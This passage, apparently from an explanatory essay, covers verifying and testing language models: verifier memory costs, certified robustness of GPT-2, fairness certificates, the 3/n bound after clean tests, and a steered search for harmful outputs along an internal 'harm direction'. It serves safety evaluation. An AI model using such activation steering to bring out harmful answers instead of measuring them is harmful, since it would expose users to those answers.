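Verification also needs a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested a digit classifier whose weights take up 1.5 megabytes. With thousands of cases open at once, the verifier needed about 1.5 gigabytes, nearly all of it for the adjustable slopes. They tried two ways of dividing the work between two graphics processors. One splits the calculation and cut memory use on a very wide network from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per processor, but it loosens the bounds in deeper networks. The other stores the weights in pieces and reassembles one layer at a time. It leaves the bounds unchanged and saved 34 to 39 per cent of memory on wide networks. However, it saved nothing on the digit classifier once the verifier started splitting the problem into cases, because it does not divide the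 slopes between the processors.

Their largest transformer had about 75,000 parameters. The run lasted ten rounds of splitting and used about a gigabyte of memory on each processor. It showed that the divided program computes the same bounds as the original, which is useful engineering, but GPT-2 is more than 1,600 times larger. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, and checking attention in just the second layer took about 45 minutes per input. Their program certified 41 per cent of cases, while attacks failed in 91 per cent.

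### No formula for a good answer

Even with faster verifiers, verification requires a precisely stated property, and some useful requirements on language models can be stated this way. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) develops certificates of fairness, such as a guarantee that a classifier's output stays the same when one gendered word replaces another. This requirement can be stated precisely because the output is one of a few labels and the correct relation between the two outputs is clear.

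Open-ended text has no such relation. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token 21 per cent of the time. It is hard to say how many of those changes were mistakes, because a synonym may justify a different prediction. For example, a writer is more likely to mention a ship after "voyage" than after "journey".

Requirements such as "never give harmful advice" are harder still, because nobody can list all the harmful answers. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines harm by an oracle, which may be a list of banned words, a second trained network or a human moderator. In principle, a verifier could treat the language model and the second network as one large network and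 prove that the second never flags an answer as harmful. But the second network can misclassify answers, so the proof would not rule out every harmful answer.

### What a clean test result supports

For now, people who want to know how a large language model behaves have to test it. Suppose that n independent tests all pass and that the model's true failure rate on such tests is p. The chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. If p were above the value at which this chance equals 5 per cent, a clean result would have been unlikely. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

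p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n.

After 300 clean tests the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 per cent, and after 3,000 it is 0.1 per cent. A model that answers a million requests a day could pass all 3,000 tests and still fail up to 1,000 times a day. It takes about 3 million clean tests to support a claim that the rate is below one in a million. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which splits the 5 per cent between an upper and a lower limit. Its upper limit after n clean tests is about 3.7/n.

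As with the random tests of the two-neuron network, the bound covers only inputs that arise in the same way as the test inputs, so it does not cover inputs found by deliberately searching for failures. If the test questions are in English and half the users write in Hindi, the bound does not apply to those users. If developers correct the model after each failure and rerun the same questions, a final run without failures no longer comes from independent tests.

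Nazeri and colleagues apply the method to a single fixed prompt, so the randomness comes from the model, which picks each token at random, weighted by its scores. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. For one prompt, they saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. A guarantee measured at one temperature therefore does not carry over to another, even for the same model and prompt.

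When harmful answers are very rare, random sampling may never produce one, and the lower limit on their probability stays at zero. Nazeri and colleagues get a better lower limit by steering the search. They find a direction in the model's internal numbers that is associated with harmful answers, and use it to choose which continuations to explore. For each harmful answer they find, they multiply the probabilities that the unsteered model gives to its tokens. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, the model produces it once in 1,000 attempts on average. Adding up the probabilities of different harmful answers gives a lower limit that is certain, given the oracle's judgements, even if the steering was crude.

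This resembles falsification, but it also gives the probability of each counterexample. Random tests are still needed to establish an upper limit on the failure rate.
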